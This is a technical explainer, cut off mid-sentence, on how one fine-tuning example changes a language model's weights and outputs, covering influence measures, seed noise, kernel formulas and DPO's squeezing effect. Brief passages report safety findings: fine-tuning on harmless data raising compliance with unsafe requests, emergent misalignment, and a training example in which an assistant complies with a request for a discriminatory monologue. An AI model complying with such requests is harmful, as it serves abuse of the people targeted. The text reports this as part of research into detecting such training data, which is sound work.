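# How a Single Fine-Tuning Example Changes a Language Model

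## What it means to ask what one example did

Fine-tuning further trains a language model that has already learned from a large body of general text. A developer collects examples of the behaviour they want, usually prompts paired with the responses the model ought to give, and adjusts the model to make such responses more probable. AI companies use fine-tuning to turn a text predictor into an assistant, and their customers use it to adapt that assistant to a trade or a house style. Fine-tuning sets range from a few dozen examples to several million. Nobody can yet reliably determine how any particular example changes the finished model.

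For decades, statisticians have asked the same question about simpler models. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, traces the oldest method to Cook and Weisberg, who in 1982 used the name "case deletion diagnostics" for deleting one data point, refitting the model and comparing the results. In *Can LLMs learn from a single example?* (2023), Howard and Whitaker fine-tuned a language model on multiple-choice science questions and saw loss curves suggesting that it had memorised questions after seeing them once. Their observation concerns recall of the example itself. It is harder to find out whether an example also changes the model's answers to other questions, partly because researchers mean several different things by "the effect of an example".

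### From a prompt and a response to a change in the weights

A language model is a very large function with adjustable numbers, its weights. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a training example, or data point, is a prompt $x$ with a response $y$. The training program measures how improbable the model finds that response, token by token:

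$$\ell(\theta; x, y) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $\ell$ is the loss, which is high when the model gives the response a low probability. The loss often leaves out the prompt's tokens. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026), for instance, computes the loss only on the assistant's tokens, so the example directly trains the model to produce the answer but not the question.

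The gradient of the loss is the direction in which changing the weights would raise the loss fastest. A training step moves the weights a little way against it, averaged over a batch $\mathcal{B}_t$ of $B$ examples:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta_t}{B} \sum_{z \in \mathcal{B}_t} \nabla \ell(\theta_t; z)$$

The learning rate $\eta_t$ sets the size of the step. Optimisers such as Adam also keep running averages of past gradients and of their squares, so the same gradient can produce different steps at two points in one run.

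Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned small open models on 14,624 instruction–response pairs, making five passes in batches of 64, or about 1,140 steps. Each pair appears in only five of those steps, each time as one of 64 in the batch. The researchers used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small addition to them, built from pairs of thin matrices.

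### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and sends it up through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. The running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write a layer's work as

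$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention part has made its addition. That part consists of attention heads working side by side, which mainly move information from one token's position to another's. The MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) work on each position separately; they transform what is there and often supply stored facts. The vectors computed along the way are activations. They differ with every input, whereas the weights stay put once training ends.

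A single number in these vectors often varies with several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for directions instead. In the simplest version, a feature is a direction $\phi$ such that the projection $\phi^\top h$ measures how strongly a concept is present. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses one direction to detect a concept in the activations. A steering vector is a fixed vector that a researcher adds to the activations to change the model's behaviour without changing its weights. To find features without naming concepts in advance, researchers often train a separate network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to split activations into many directions, and then try to interpret each one. Barez and colleagues consider it a useful approximation to treat concepts as directions, but they list counterexamples. They also warn that a direction that steers refusal may not be the only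 place where the model represents refusal.

### One name, four quantities

Suppose a developer fine-tunes an assistant on 10,000 pairs. In one of them the prompt is "My landlord won't return my deposit. What can I do?" and the response is "I can't help with legal questions. Please see a lawyer." The developer wants to know how this pair affects the chance that the assistant declines a different question, about whether an employer may cut someone's hours without notice. Before fine-tuning the chance is 10 per cent. (The pair is invented, and so is every figure given for it below.)

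The one-step effect takes the least compute to measure. After a single training step on the landlord pair, the chance that the model refuses the employment question is now 12 per cent. The result depends on the weights at the time of the step. Li and colleagues run their version, the "tail-patch" test, at the end of training. They take one more step on the examples that a method has picked out and check whether the answer under study becomes more probable.

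Training on the pair alone gives a very different figure. After fifty steps, the assistant might decline the employment question 90 per cent of the time, and decline requests for recipes as well, because no other examples counteract the change to the weights. This is evidence of the effect the pair can have, which may be much larger than the effect it had as one of 10,000 examples.

The counterfactual effect is the difference between the model trained with the example and the model trained identically without it. For a measured quantity $m$, a dataset $D$, an example $z$ and a seed $s$ (the number that fixes the run's random choices), it is

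$$\Delta_s(z) = m(\theta_s(D)) - m(\theta_s(D \setminus z))$$

If forty other pairs in the set also decline legal questions, the assistant will learn to decline them with or without the landlord pair. For example, if the refusal rate ends at 71 per cent with that pair and 68 per cent without it, the pair's counterfactual effect is three percentage points.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, connect this quantity to the single step. They remove an example $z^*$ from one particular step $t_s$ of one particular run, leave every later batch as it was, and approximate the change in the final loss on a test item $z'$ as

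$$\eta_{t_s}\, \nabla \ell(\theta_T; z')^\top \left[\prod_{k=t_s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_k H_k)\right] \nabla \ell(\theta_{t_s}; z^*)$$

The term on the right is the example's gradient when the run used it, and the term on the left is the test item's gradient at the end of training. In between, each later step multiplies the example's original update by a matrix that depends on $H_k$, the curvature of the loss on that step's batch. If the curvature were zero, the update would reach the end of training unchanged. In practice, later examples shrink it, and similar ones shrink it most. Wang and colleagues give the example of a text about quantum computing early in training, which matters less to the final model if many similar texts follow and more if few do. Influence functions, the standard formulas for estimating an example's effect without retraining, give two identical examples the same score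 wherever they appear in the run.

The effect also depends on the random seed, which determines the order of the batches and the starting values of any newly added weights, such as LoRA's. With a second seed, the landlord pair might lower refusal by two points. The seed-averaged effect is the mean of $\Delta_s(z)$ over many seeds, perhaps a fifth of a point here. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes the usual way to estimate this kind of causal effect, which is to run both versions with the same seed, subtract the results, repeat with other seeds, and report the average difference with a confidence interval.

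Seed noise is large compared with the effect one example is likely to have. Fraser and colleagues trained five models per condition on the same data with the same settings. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 0.73 or 0.82 of the unsafe requests depending on the seed, a gap of about 40 requests out of 440. An average can hide further differences between seeds. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025), two seeds gave the same 60 per cent accuracy, but only 20 per cent of their predictions overlapped.

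The amount of noise depends on what one measures. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three runs that differed only in seed. Two scored near 76 and the third scored 68.7. The extra control run behind that comparison invalidated five conclusions the researchers had already written down. Yet all three models reasoned in Greek every time, as intended, and at about the same length. An example's effect on such stable behavior should be much easier to detect than its effect on accuracy.

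Even the mean over seeds doesn't show whether an example changes how much the runs vary. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat training as a draw from a distribution of possible models and ask how an example changes the whole distribution. In a small regression problem, they found a data point whose removal shifted the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary far more between runs. Similarly, removing the landlord pair could leave average refusal at 70 per cent but cause individual runs to stray to 50 or 90.

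Whether to average at all depends on who is asking. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the expected error of any forecast $\hat f$ of a training outcome $f$ into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f)$$

A better method can shrink the first term. The second comes from the randomness of training, so knowing more about the data does not reduce it. Fixing the seed makes it zero, but changes the question to what the example did to this specific model. A company investigating a model it has already released needs the answer to that question. Someone deciding whether to include the landlord pair in next month's training set needs the average effect across possible runs, since the run has not happened yet.

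*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) concludes that researchers should decide which quantity they want before choosing a method to approximate it. It also identifies a limit to the definitions above. When a model's behaviour helps determine its later training data, removing one example changes the data that follow, so "trained identically without it" no longer has an obvious meaning. Supervised fine-tuning on a fixed dataset avoids this problem.

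### Outputs, activations and weights

Each of the four quantities depends on the choice of $m$. So far $m$ has been an output, the probability of refusing. It could instead be an activation, such as the projection onto a refusal direction while the model processes the employment question. One could also compare the weights to see which matrices the pair changed and by how much.

These levels don't always change together. Weights can change without any visible effect on the prompts tested, and the same output can have different internal causes. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) separates two such causes for refusal. Its method fits a simple regression that predicts the model's tendency to refuse from a small set of SAE features, then examines how one SFT pair changes that relation, either by shifting how strongly the features activate or by shifting the tendency to refuse. The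 landlord pair might make a "legal matters" feature respond more strongly to the employment question, or it might leave the feature's response unchanged and make refusal more likely at any given activation. A developer who counts refusals cannot tell which happened, and the two changes would affect other prompts differently.

After fine-tuning, a model may also retain an ability that no longer shows in its outputs. *How does fine-tuning affect your model?*, a study of small synthetic tasks, found through pruning and probing that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and tends to add a minimal transformation on top of them.

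### Predicting an effect and explaining it

Training data attribution methods score training examples by how much they contributed to a given behaviour. These scores can be accurate without explaining anything about the model. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets from the instruction data of Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, and their method's predictions of the test losses had a 0.97 correlation with the actual losses. But the predictions don't show which attention heads or features the data had altered.

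Barez and colleagues call an analysis mechanistic if it engages with the model's internals and supports causal claims by intervening on them, for example by deleting a component or steering along a direction. They say data attribution alone does not meet that standard. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes mechanistic interpretability as taking a network apart, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and testing them. A mechanistic account of the landlord pair would identify the parts that the pair's gradient changed, explain how those parts turn a legal question into a refusal, and show that reversing the change removes the refusal.

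Even when forecasts are good, a correct mechanistic explanation would be useful because it would also cover prompts nobody thought of, while an attribution score covers only the quantity somebody chose to measure. Sharkey and colleagues count knowledge of mechanisms as understanding if it lets people predict a network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach other practical goals. But Barez and colleagues caution that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete, and that finding a mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour. Little work has yet combined attribution with the study of mechanisms, and *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) describes the influence of training data on a model's internal functional components as largely unexplored.

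### What a workable account would have to do

Knowing what individual examples do matters for safety because even harmless-looking data can do harm. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned models on two ordinary instruction sets with the safety-related questions removed, and the models still fulfilled a substantially larger share of unsafe requests than before. Training on a narrow set of bad examples can produce broad misbehaviour, known as emergent misalignment. Developers would like to catch the responsible examples before training. Barez and colleagues describe one approach that uses persona vectors, which are directions in activation space for traits such as sycophancy. Projecting the training data onto such a vector flags individual samples likely to induce the trait.

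If the bad behaviour has already appeared, the task is to trace it to the training data. Goodfire, an interpretability company, traced a model's compliance with certain harmful requests to data points from preference training, each of which pairs an accepted response with a rejected one. Goodfire's probe ranked the data points better than a language model acting as judge or a gradient-based method and, once trained, did so at a tenth of the cost.

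Li and colleagues found a suspicious SFT example for OLMo-3-7B, an open model. The user asks for a discriminatory monologue under a fictional pretext, and the assistant considers the safety problem, adds a disclaimer and complies. Two gradient-based methods ranked this example as the most influential for many sensitive but different queries, on subjects such as verbal abuse and legal negligence. A similarity search missed it. Li and colleagues suggest replacing such responses with safer ones and testing the model again, but this is so far only a proposal. The evidence for the example's role consists of influence scores and one-step tests, which don't show what a full training run without it would have produced.

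A framework that served all these purposes would have to pass four tests:

1. It predicts before training. Given the model and a candidate example, it forecasts the change in behaviour while there is still time to leave the example out.
2. It explains through the model's internals, naming the features or components that carry the effect, and interventions on them bear the explanation out.
3. It survives retraining. When somebody removes or rewrites the example and runs the training again, with enough seeds to see past the noise, the predicted change appears.
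4. It is affordable at the size of real models and datasets.

The last two conflict. Measuring the counterfactual effect of every pair in Fraser and colleagues' dataset would take 14,625 fine-tuning runs for a single seed. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) reports that researchers who check attribution methods by retraining commonly average over about five or more runs, and five would bring the total above 73,000. Li and colleagues measured such effects on GPT2-small, a model with 124 million parameters, using only 1,024 training sequences. They removed 50 of the sequences one at a time and repeated everything with 50 seeds, which took 2,550 training runs. Within each matched pair of runs, the only difference in training was that the batch with the missing sequence was one sequence shorter. The better of the two estimation methods they compared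 ranked the 50 removals with an average correlation of about 0.40 to the measured effects.

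## Theory: what one training step does to predictions and weights

"The effect of an example" can mean four different quantities, and only the one-step effect has a formula simple enough to work out by hand. A single step changes the weights so little that we can treat the model as linear in its weights. The chain rule then gives the change in any prediction, and shows what an example must have in common with another prompt to affect the model's answer to it.

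### How a step on one prompt changes the prediction on another

In the simplest case, the model reads a prompt $x$ and predicts a single token $y$. It computes a score, called a logit, for each of the $V$ tokens in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these logits, $u(x)$, into probabilities, $p_v = e^{u_v} / \sum_w e^{u_w}$. If the training program takes one step of plain gradient descent on $(x, y)$, how do the log-probabilities on a different prompt $x'$ change?

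The loss depends on the weights only through the logits, so its gradient is $J(x)^\top G(x,y)$. Here $J(x)$ holds the derivative of every logit with respect to every weight, and $G(x,y)$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits. The step changes the weights by $-\eta$ times this gradient. To first order, the logits on $x'$ change by $J(x')$ times the change in the weights, which comes to $-\eta\, J(x')J(x)^\top G(x,y)$. One more matrix, $A(x')$, converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, write the result as

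$$\Delta \log p(\cdot \mid x') = -\eta\, A(x')\, K(x', x)\, G(x, y) + O(\eta^2), \qquad K(x', x) = J(x')J(x)^\top$$

The last term of the sum collects everything that the linear approximation leaves out, and it shrinks with the square of the learning rate.

For the usual loss, $G$ equals $p(x) - e_y$, the model's current probabilities minus a vector with a 1 at the correct token and 0 everywhere else. If the model already gives the correct token a probability of 0.99, $G$ is close to zero and the step barely changes any prediction. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls this factor the prediction gap and compares it to a force in mechanics.

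$K$, the empirical neural tangent kernel, determines how much of that force reaches $x'$. It is a $V \times V$ matrix in which each entry is the inner product of two gradients, one of a logit on $x'$ and one of a logit on $x$. A large positive entry means that weight changes which raise the logit on $x$ also raise the logit on $x'$. If the entry is zero, those changes do not affect the logit on $x'$. The kernel therefore measures similarity between $x$ and $x'$, but only for this model with its current weights. By this measure, two questions about housing law might be much less similar than two questions on unrelated subjects.

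Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities, so the matrix $A(x') = I - \mathbf{1}p(x')^\top$ subtracts the average logit change, weighted by the current probabilities, from each logit's change.

Ren and Sutherland illustrate the formula with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Training on an image of a 4 raises the probability the network assigns to "4" for other images of 4s. It also raises that probability for images of 9s, because images of the two digits have similar gradients. The network's predictions for digits that look nothing like a 4 hardly change.

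The arithmetic is easy to follow in a toy language model with three tokens. Its last layer multiplies an activation $h$ of length one by an output matrix $W$ to get the logits, $u = Wh$, and training changes only $W$. All three tokens start out equally likely in every context. The kernel is then the identity matrix times the inner product of the two activations, which is also their cosine similarity because both have length one. For a step towards the first token, $G = (-\tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{1}{3})$. With a learning rate of 0.3, the logits in the same context change by $(0.2, -0.1, -0.1)$, and the target token's probability rises from 0.333 to 0.403. Other contexts receive a share of the change in proportion to their cosine:

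| Cosine with the training context | Change in the target's logit | Target's probability after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.20 | 0.403 |
| 0.5 | +0.10 | 0.367 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.333 |
| −0.5 | −0.10 | 0.301 |

The formula predicts that the target's log-probability rises by 0.200 in the training context. It actually rises by 0.190, and the difference is the $O(\eta^2)$ term. At a cosine of 0.5, the change is half as large and the error about a quarter as large.

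Real models differ from this toy model because training also changes the layers that compute $h$, and because their activations are rarely orthogonal. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, splits the kernel into two parts. The representation part is the inner product of the final activations, which is the toy model's entire kernel. The gradient part depends on how a step would change the activations. Between different samples, the average cosine of the final activations was 0.606 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.656 in Qwen2.5-3B, both small open models. At a cosine of 0.6, the toy model's target token would reach a probability of 0.374 even in a context unrelated to the training example. Tomihari also proves that if these inner products are never negative, the representation part raises the trained token the most in every context. So if a step on the landlord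 pair makes refusals more likely for legal questions but not for recipes, much of that difference has to come from the gradient part.

### Whole responses, and what the formula gets right

Responses in a fine-tuning set have many tokens. In supervised fine-tuning, the model predicts each one from the prompt and the response's own earlier tokens, never from text it has just generated. Ren and Sutherland can therefore treat every position as a context of its own and add up the contributions. If $c_l$ stands for the prompt followed by the first $l-1$ tokens of the response, then for any other context $c'$

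$$\Delta \log p(\cdot \mid c') \approx -\eta \sum_{l=1}^{L} A(c')\, K(c', c_l)\, G(c_l, y_l)$$

In the landlord pair, the push towards "can't" after "I" and the push towards "lawyer" near the end are two terms of this sum, and they may affect quite different prompts. Evaluating the sum takes a lot of compute, and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which applies the decomposition to models that refuse harmless requests, considers only the first token of each response.

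Calculating a language model's kernel directly would take an enormous amount of computation, since $J$ has a column for every weight. So Ren and Sutherland tested the formula's qualitative predictions. They fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples from each of two public datasets. For 500 of the prompts, they also wrote or collected other responses, such as paraphrases of the training response, answers to other questions and scrambled sentences. Every 25 updates, they measured the probability the model assigned to each response.

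The training responses became more probable throughout. Paraphrases rose slightly at first and then fell, although the model never trained on them. A possible explanation from the formula is that the prediction gap is large early on, and the kernel spreads some of the increase to similar text. As the gap shrinks, the main remaining effect is that probabilities must add up to one, so any gain for the training response has to come from other responses. Scrambled versions of the training response should receive almost none of the early increase, and they did fall from the start.

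Similarity under the kernel did not always match similarity in meaning. Paraphrases that kept the training response's format but changed its meaning usually ended up more probable than those that kept its meaning but changed its format. Responses written by ChatGPT all behaved as if they were similar, regardless of topic.

In the same experiment, the right answer to one training question also became steadily more probable as an answer to other, unrelated training questions. Ren and Sutherland propose that this is why fine-tuned models sometimes hallucinate by borrowing facts or phrases from an example on another subject. All these curves support the direction of the predicted effects, but they are averages over 500 prompts and several passes through the data, so they do not measure how much any single example contributed.

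### The squeezing effect

In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used form of preference training, each step tries to raise the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The rejected response enters the formula with its sign reversed:

$$\Delta \log p(\cdot \mid c') \approx -\eta\, A(c')\big[K(c', c^+)\,G^+ - K(c', c^-)\,G^-\big], \qquad G^{\pm} = \beta(1-a)\big(p(c^\pm) - e_{y^\pm}\big)$$

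This version is for one-token responses. The setting $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. When the model separates the two responses well, $a$ approaches 1, which weakens the step.

Several research groups had noticed that during DPO even the chosen response often becomes less probable. If both responses lose probability, other outputs must gain it. Suppose the toy model's three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and a step with the same learning rate of 0.3 pushes the third token down. The logits change by $0.3 \times (0.90, 0.08, -0.98)$. The third token falls from 0.020 to 0.012, but the second loses even more, falling from 0.080 to 0.064. The first token gains all the probability the other two lose and rises to 0.924. Pushing a token down raises each of the other logits in proportion to its token's current probability, so the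 most likely token gains most. Had the three tokens been equally likely, the first and second would both have risen to 0.365.

Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. For models like the toy one, where only the output matrix changes, they prove that the penalised token's probability always falls and that of the most likely other token always rises. The remaining tokens' probabilities tend to fall, especially when the distribution has a sharp peak and the penalised token was already improbable. Both conditions are common. Pretrained models make peaked predictions, and the rejected responses often come from people or another model, so the model in training may always have been unlikely to produce them.

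In the DPO experiments, every type of tracked response lost probability except the sequence made up of the model's own top choice at each position, whose log-probability rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes. The training response rose more slowly under supervised fine-tuning, from −130 to −90. A sequence of top choices is not necessarily a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration of probability may explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after long preference training.

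The proof covers only the push against the rejected response, but DPO also pushes towards the chosen one. At the first token, both responses follow the same prompt, so the two $p$ terms cancel and the step favours one token over the other. Squeezing can start only once the responses have diverged, so that their contexts differ. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take both images and text, attributes the effect to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already separates easily from the chosen ones. The factor $1-a$ should reduce the gradient to near zero for such pairs, but it often doesn't shrink it enough.

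Ren and Sutherland also tried a remedy, and its success supports the theory better than the curves do. They first ran supervised fine-tuning on both the chosen and the rejected responses, so that the rejected ones were no longer improbable when DPO began. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than one trained in the ordinary way, winning 47 per cent of comparisons with ChatGPT as the judge. After four passes of DPO, it won 69 per cent with ChatGPT as the judge and 60 per cent with Claude.

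Because of squeezing, a preference pair can make a response more probable even though that response resembles neither half of the pair. A developer who looks for training data similar to a bad output could therefore miss the examples that caused it.

### The same step inside a weight matrix

For a single example, the change in the weights also has a simple form. Consider any weight matrix $W$ in the network. At token position $i$ it receives an activation $h_i$ and produces $Wh_i$. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients, starts from the loss and works back through the layers. When it reaches this matrix it has an error vector $\delta_i$, the derivative of the loss with respect to $Wh_i$. The gradient for the matrix is

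$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i h_i^\top$$

Each term is an outer product, a matrix in which every column is a multiple of $\delta_i$ and every row a multiple of $h_i$, so it has rank one. A sum of $n$ such matrices has rank at most $n$, so the rank of an example's gradient cannot exceed its number of tokens. The landlord example has about 25 tokens. Its whole gradient for a 4,096 by 16,384 matrix, which contains 67 million weights, can therefore be described by 25 pairs of vectors, or about half a million numbers.

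Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, proved this bound and checked it in GPT-2 and Llama2-7B with 100 short factual prompts. Outside the last layer, the rank equalled the number of tokens more than 98.5 per cent of the time. In the last layer it was one, because they computed the loss on a single predicted token and the last MLP can influence only the prediction at its own position.

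The outer products also show how the step affects a new input. When the matrix later receives an activation $h'$, its output differs from before by

$$-\eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} (h_i^\top h')\, \delta_i$$

The arithmetic is the same as in the toy model, but it applies to a matrix at any depth. The update resembles a lookup table in which $h_i$ is the key and $-\delta_i$ is the value. The better a new input matches a key, the more of that key's value it retrieves. If all inputs match the keys about equally well, the step adds nearly the same vector for every input, much as a steering vector would.

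Katz and colleagues used this form to work out how a step changes an MLP layer, which has two matrices. The first determines how strongly each neuron responds to an input, and the second holds the vector that each neuron adds to the residual stream. In the first matrix, the step adds copies of the inputs $h_i$ to a neuron's weights or subtracts them, so the neuron will respond more or less strongly to similar inputs. Katz and colleagues call this the imprint. In the second matrix, the step moves the neurons' vectors against the error vectors $\delta_i$, which they call the shift.

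The prediction gap $G$ determines the direction of the shift. At the top of the network, the error vector is a sum of token embeddings, the vectors that the output matrix uses to score each token, weighted by the entries of $G$. The target token's weight is $p - 1$, which is negative, and every other token's weight is its own probability. A step against the error vector therefore moves the layer's output towards the target's embedding and away from the other tokens' embeddings, in proportion to their probabilities. Backpropagation carries the error vector along the residual stream to the earlier layers, where it adds other terms.

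To test this, Katz and colleagues decoded error vectors into tokens by multiplying them by the output matrix, a technique known as the logit lens. When a training step pushed GPT-2 small to complete "Obama grew up in" with "Paris", the error vectors at most layers decoded to "Paris", and those at some layers decoded to related words such as "Macron". In the larger GPT2-xl, the biggest updates occurred at the subject's tokens in the early layers and at the prompt's last token about a third of the way through the layers.

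They then tested the idea by editing weights directly, without backpropagation. They took the activation at the prompt's last token and the embedding of the desired answer, and added the outer product of the two to the second matrix of one MLP. In 1,000 factual edits to GPT2-xl, this changed the answer to the edited prompt about as reliably as specialised editing methods did. But it was worse than one of them, ROME, at changing the answer to paraphrases and at leaving other facts unchanged. The shift is thus enough to change the model's answer to the training prompt, but it explains much less about what carries over to other prompts, which is what the developer with the landlord pair wants to know.

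The analysis leaves out attention and normalisation layers, and Katz and colleagues are unsure whether the logit lens gives meaningful results in the earliest layers. Their setting is also simpler than ordinary fine-tuning, with one prompt, one target token and one plain gradient step. A batch of 64 examples as long as the landlord pair could have a gradient of rank 1,600. Adam also changes the rank, because it rescales every weight's gradient separately.

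### When single steps add up

Fine-tuning usually takes hundreds or thousands of steps. If the kernel stayed fixed, the one-step formula would be enough to describe all of them. One could compute $K$ before training, update the prediction gaps after every step, and add up the changes. The outputs $f$ of the fine-tuned model would then be a linear function of the change in its weights:

$$f(x; \theta) \approx f(x; \theta_0) + \nabla f(x; \theta_0)^\top (\theta - \theta_0)$$

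Such a model would make it possible to forecast an example's effect before training, so it matters how closely real fine-tuning follows it.

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, require that the linear approximation hold and that the gradients stay roughly as they were before training. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small model that fills in missing words, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. Eight of the tasks met both conditions consistently. On SST-2, a sentiment task, the kernel computed before training gave 88.3 per cent accuracy with 16 examples per class, against 89.0 for actual fine-tuning. On TREC, a task of sorting questions by type, the kernel gave 56.0 per cent and fine-tuning gave 80.3.

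Their explanation is that training stays nearly linear when the prompt makes the task resemble pretraining, because the model then needs to change very little. The prompt for TREC was just a colon. They also show that LoRA roughly preserves the kernel under plain gradient descent if its matrices are large enough. But they used a lenient threshold for linearity, requiring the linearised model to achieve only half of fine-tuning's improvement. Classification from a few dozen examples also differs greatly from training an assistant on 10,000 conversations.

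A developer could instead keep training close to linear. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) do this by penalising the distance between the weights and their pretrained values. They prove a bound on the gap between the resulting model's outputs and those of its linearised version, although the bound loosens during training. They tested the penalty with LoRA on RoBERTa-base. On CoLA, a task about grammatical acceptability, a moderate penalty reduced the gap from 1.47 to 1.12 and left accuracy at about 80 per cent. A penalty five times as strong reduced the gap to 1.06 but lowered accuracy by five points.

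Their results on SST-2 are less clear. Weak penalties kept the weights closer to their starting values but widened the gap, from 2.79 with no penalty to as much as 3.40. Only the three strongest penalties brought it below 2.79. Staying near the pretrained weights evidently does not guarantee linear behaviour, and the paper's title claims more than these results support.

There is also direct evidence that the kernel drifts, though it comes from image classifiers trained from scratch. In *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that the kernel changed rapidly for about the first 2,000 steps. It then kept changing within a narrow range, rather than staying almost fixed as earlier work had suggested, and these later changes improved the model. When they switched to linearised training partway through, test accuracy was generally lower the earlier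 they switched. In one case they report, the kernel never settled into a narrow range. Fine-tuning starts from a trained network, so it may resemble the later phase more than the early one, but even in that phase a kernel computed once would gradually go out of date.

Ren and Sutherland assume only that an example's relative influence on different inputs stays fairly stable, so the kernel need not be fixed. In their digit classifier, the kernel's overall size changed a great deal during training, but the ranking of digits by similarity held steady after the first few dozen passes. For language models they could track only a lower bound on the kernel's size, and its pattern across types of response was also fairly stable. With a stable ranking, the developer could predict which prompts an example will affect most, but not that the landlord pair raises refusals from 68 to 71 per cent.

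Several small training steps on a single example can have a different effect from one large step, even when the learning rates add up to the same total. In the toy model, where the kernel never changes, ten steps with a learning rate of 0.3 raise the target token's probability from 0.333 to 0.770, while one step with a learning rate of 3 raises it to 0.909. The large step uses the full initial prediction gap, but over the ten small steps the gap shrinks as the token becomes more probable, so each step has less effect than the one before.

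In a deep network the gradient also changes direction as the weights move. If the first gradient on an example is $g$, the next one is approximately $g - \eta H g$, where $H$ is the curvature of the loss. Two steps of size $\eta$ therefore move the weights by $-2\eta g + \eta^2 H g$, while one step of size $2\eta$ moves them by $-2\eta g$. Where the loss curves steeply upwards, the extra term makes the total move smaller. A single large step lacks this correction and can overshoot so far that the loss on the example goes up.

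The size of each update also depends on the optimiser. Malladi and colleagues point out that early in training, Adam's update depends on little more than the sign of each weight's gradient. The size of the prediction gap then has little effect, so an example that the model already predicts well can move the weights as far as one that it predicts badly. Over fifty steps on the landlord pair, plain gradient descent would make smaller updates as the model learned the refusal. Adam could keep moving the weights at close to their original speed well after the model had learned it, and so keep changing the model's predictions on other prompts.

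## Experiments that insert one example into ordinary training

The one-step formula describes how an example changes a model's answers to other prompts, but not how much of that change lasts as training continues. To measure this, researchers insert a chosen text into a training run and look for its effects, ideally by comparing the model with an otherwise identical one trained without the text.

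*Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (Matelsky, Ungar and Kording, 2024) describes an early experiment that trained on each example alone, without the rest of a run. The researchers trained a fresh copy of Phi-3, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, on each sample in a small set. They made one pass with a batch size of one, which took less than a second, and recorded how the loss changed on every other sample. They called the resulting table an empirical influence function because they measured the changes instead of estimating them with a formula.

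The researchers tested whether the pattern of changes was logical, using invented words to rule out prior knowledge. For example, "a klarbu is a pimjon" and "all pimjons have a greev" together imply "a klarbu has a greev". Training on the two premises barely changed the probability of the conclusion or its negation. After separate training on "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C", the model was as likely to produce "C is bigger than A" as "A is bigger than C". It did much better when the premises were in its prompt.

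The one-step formula may explain this. Under plain gradient descent, one sample's effect on another's loss depends on the inner product of their gradients, which is the same in both directions, whereas implication runs in only one. A small image classifier had nearly symmetric influences, as the formula predicts. Phi-3's influences were less symmetric, but the asymmetries did not follow the logic of the sentences and varied greatly with the choice of invented words. The test was also harsh, because the learning rate was only one millionth and the model had almost no training in which to combine two facts.

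### How a surprising word spreads

In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) inserted texts into training on other data. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to generate most of Outlandish, a dataset of 1,320 short texts. Each text contains one of twelve keywords (three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods). The 110 texts for each keyword range from true statements through exaggerations and falsehoods to randomly shuffled words, so the model assigns the keyword a high probability in some contexts and a low one in others. One text starts with hurricanes and ends with the claim that "the feeling of joy is most often associated with the color vermilion".

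Every text had its own training run, in which it took one of the eight places in each batch. This went on for 20 consecutive batches if the other seven examples came from Alpaca, a public instruction set, and for 40 if they came from Wikipedia. Sun and colleagues then calculated two scores. If $x_{key}$ is the keyword and $X_c$ the text leading up to it, the memorisation score is

$$S_{\text{mem}} = \frac{P_{\text{after}}(x_{key} \mid X_c)}{P_{\text{before}}(x_{key} \mid X_c)}$$

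The priming score is the same ratio averaged over other prompts $X_T$ on the keyword's theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is":

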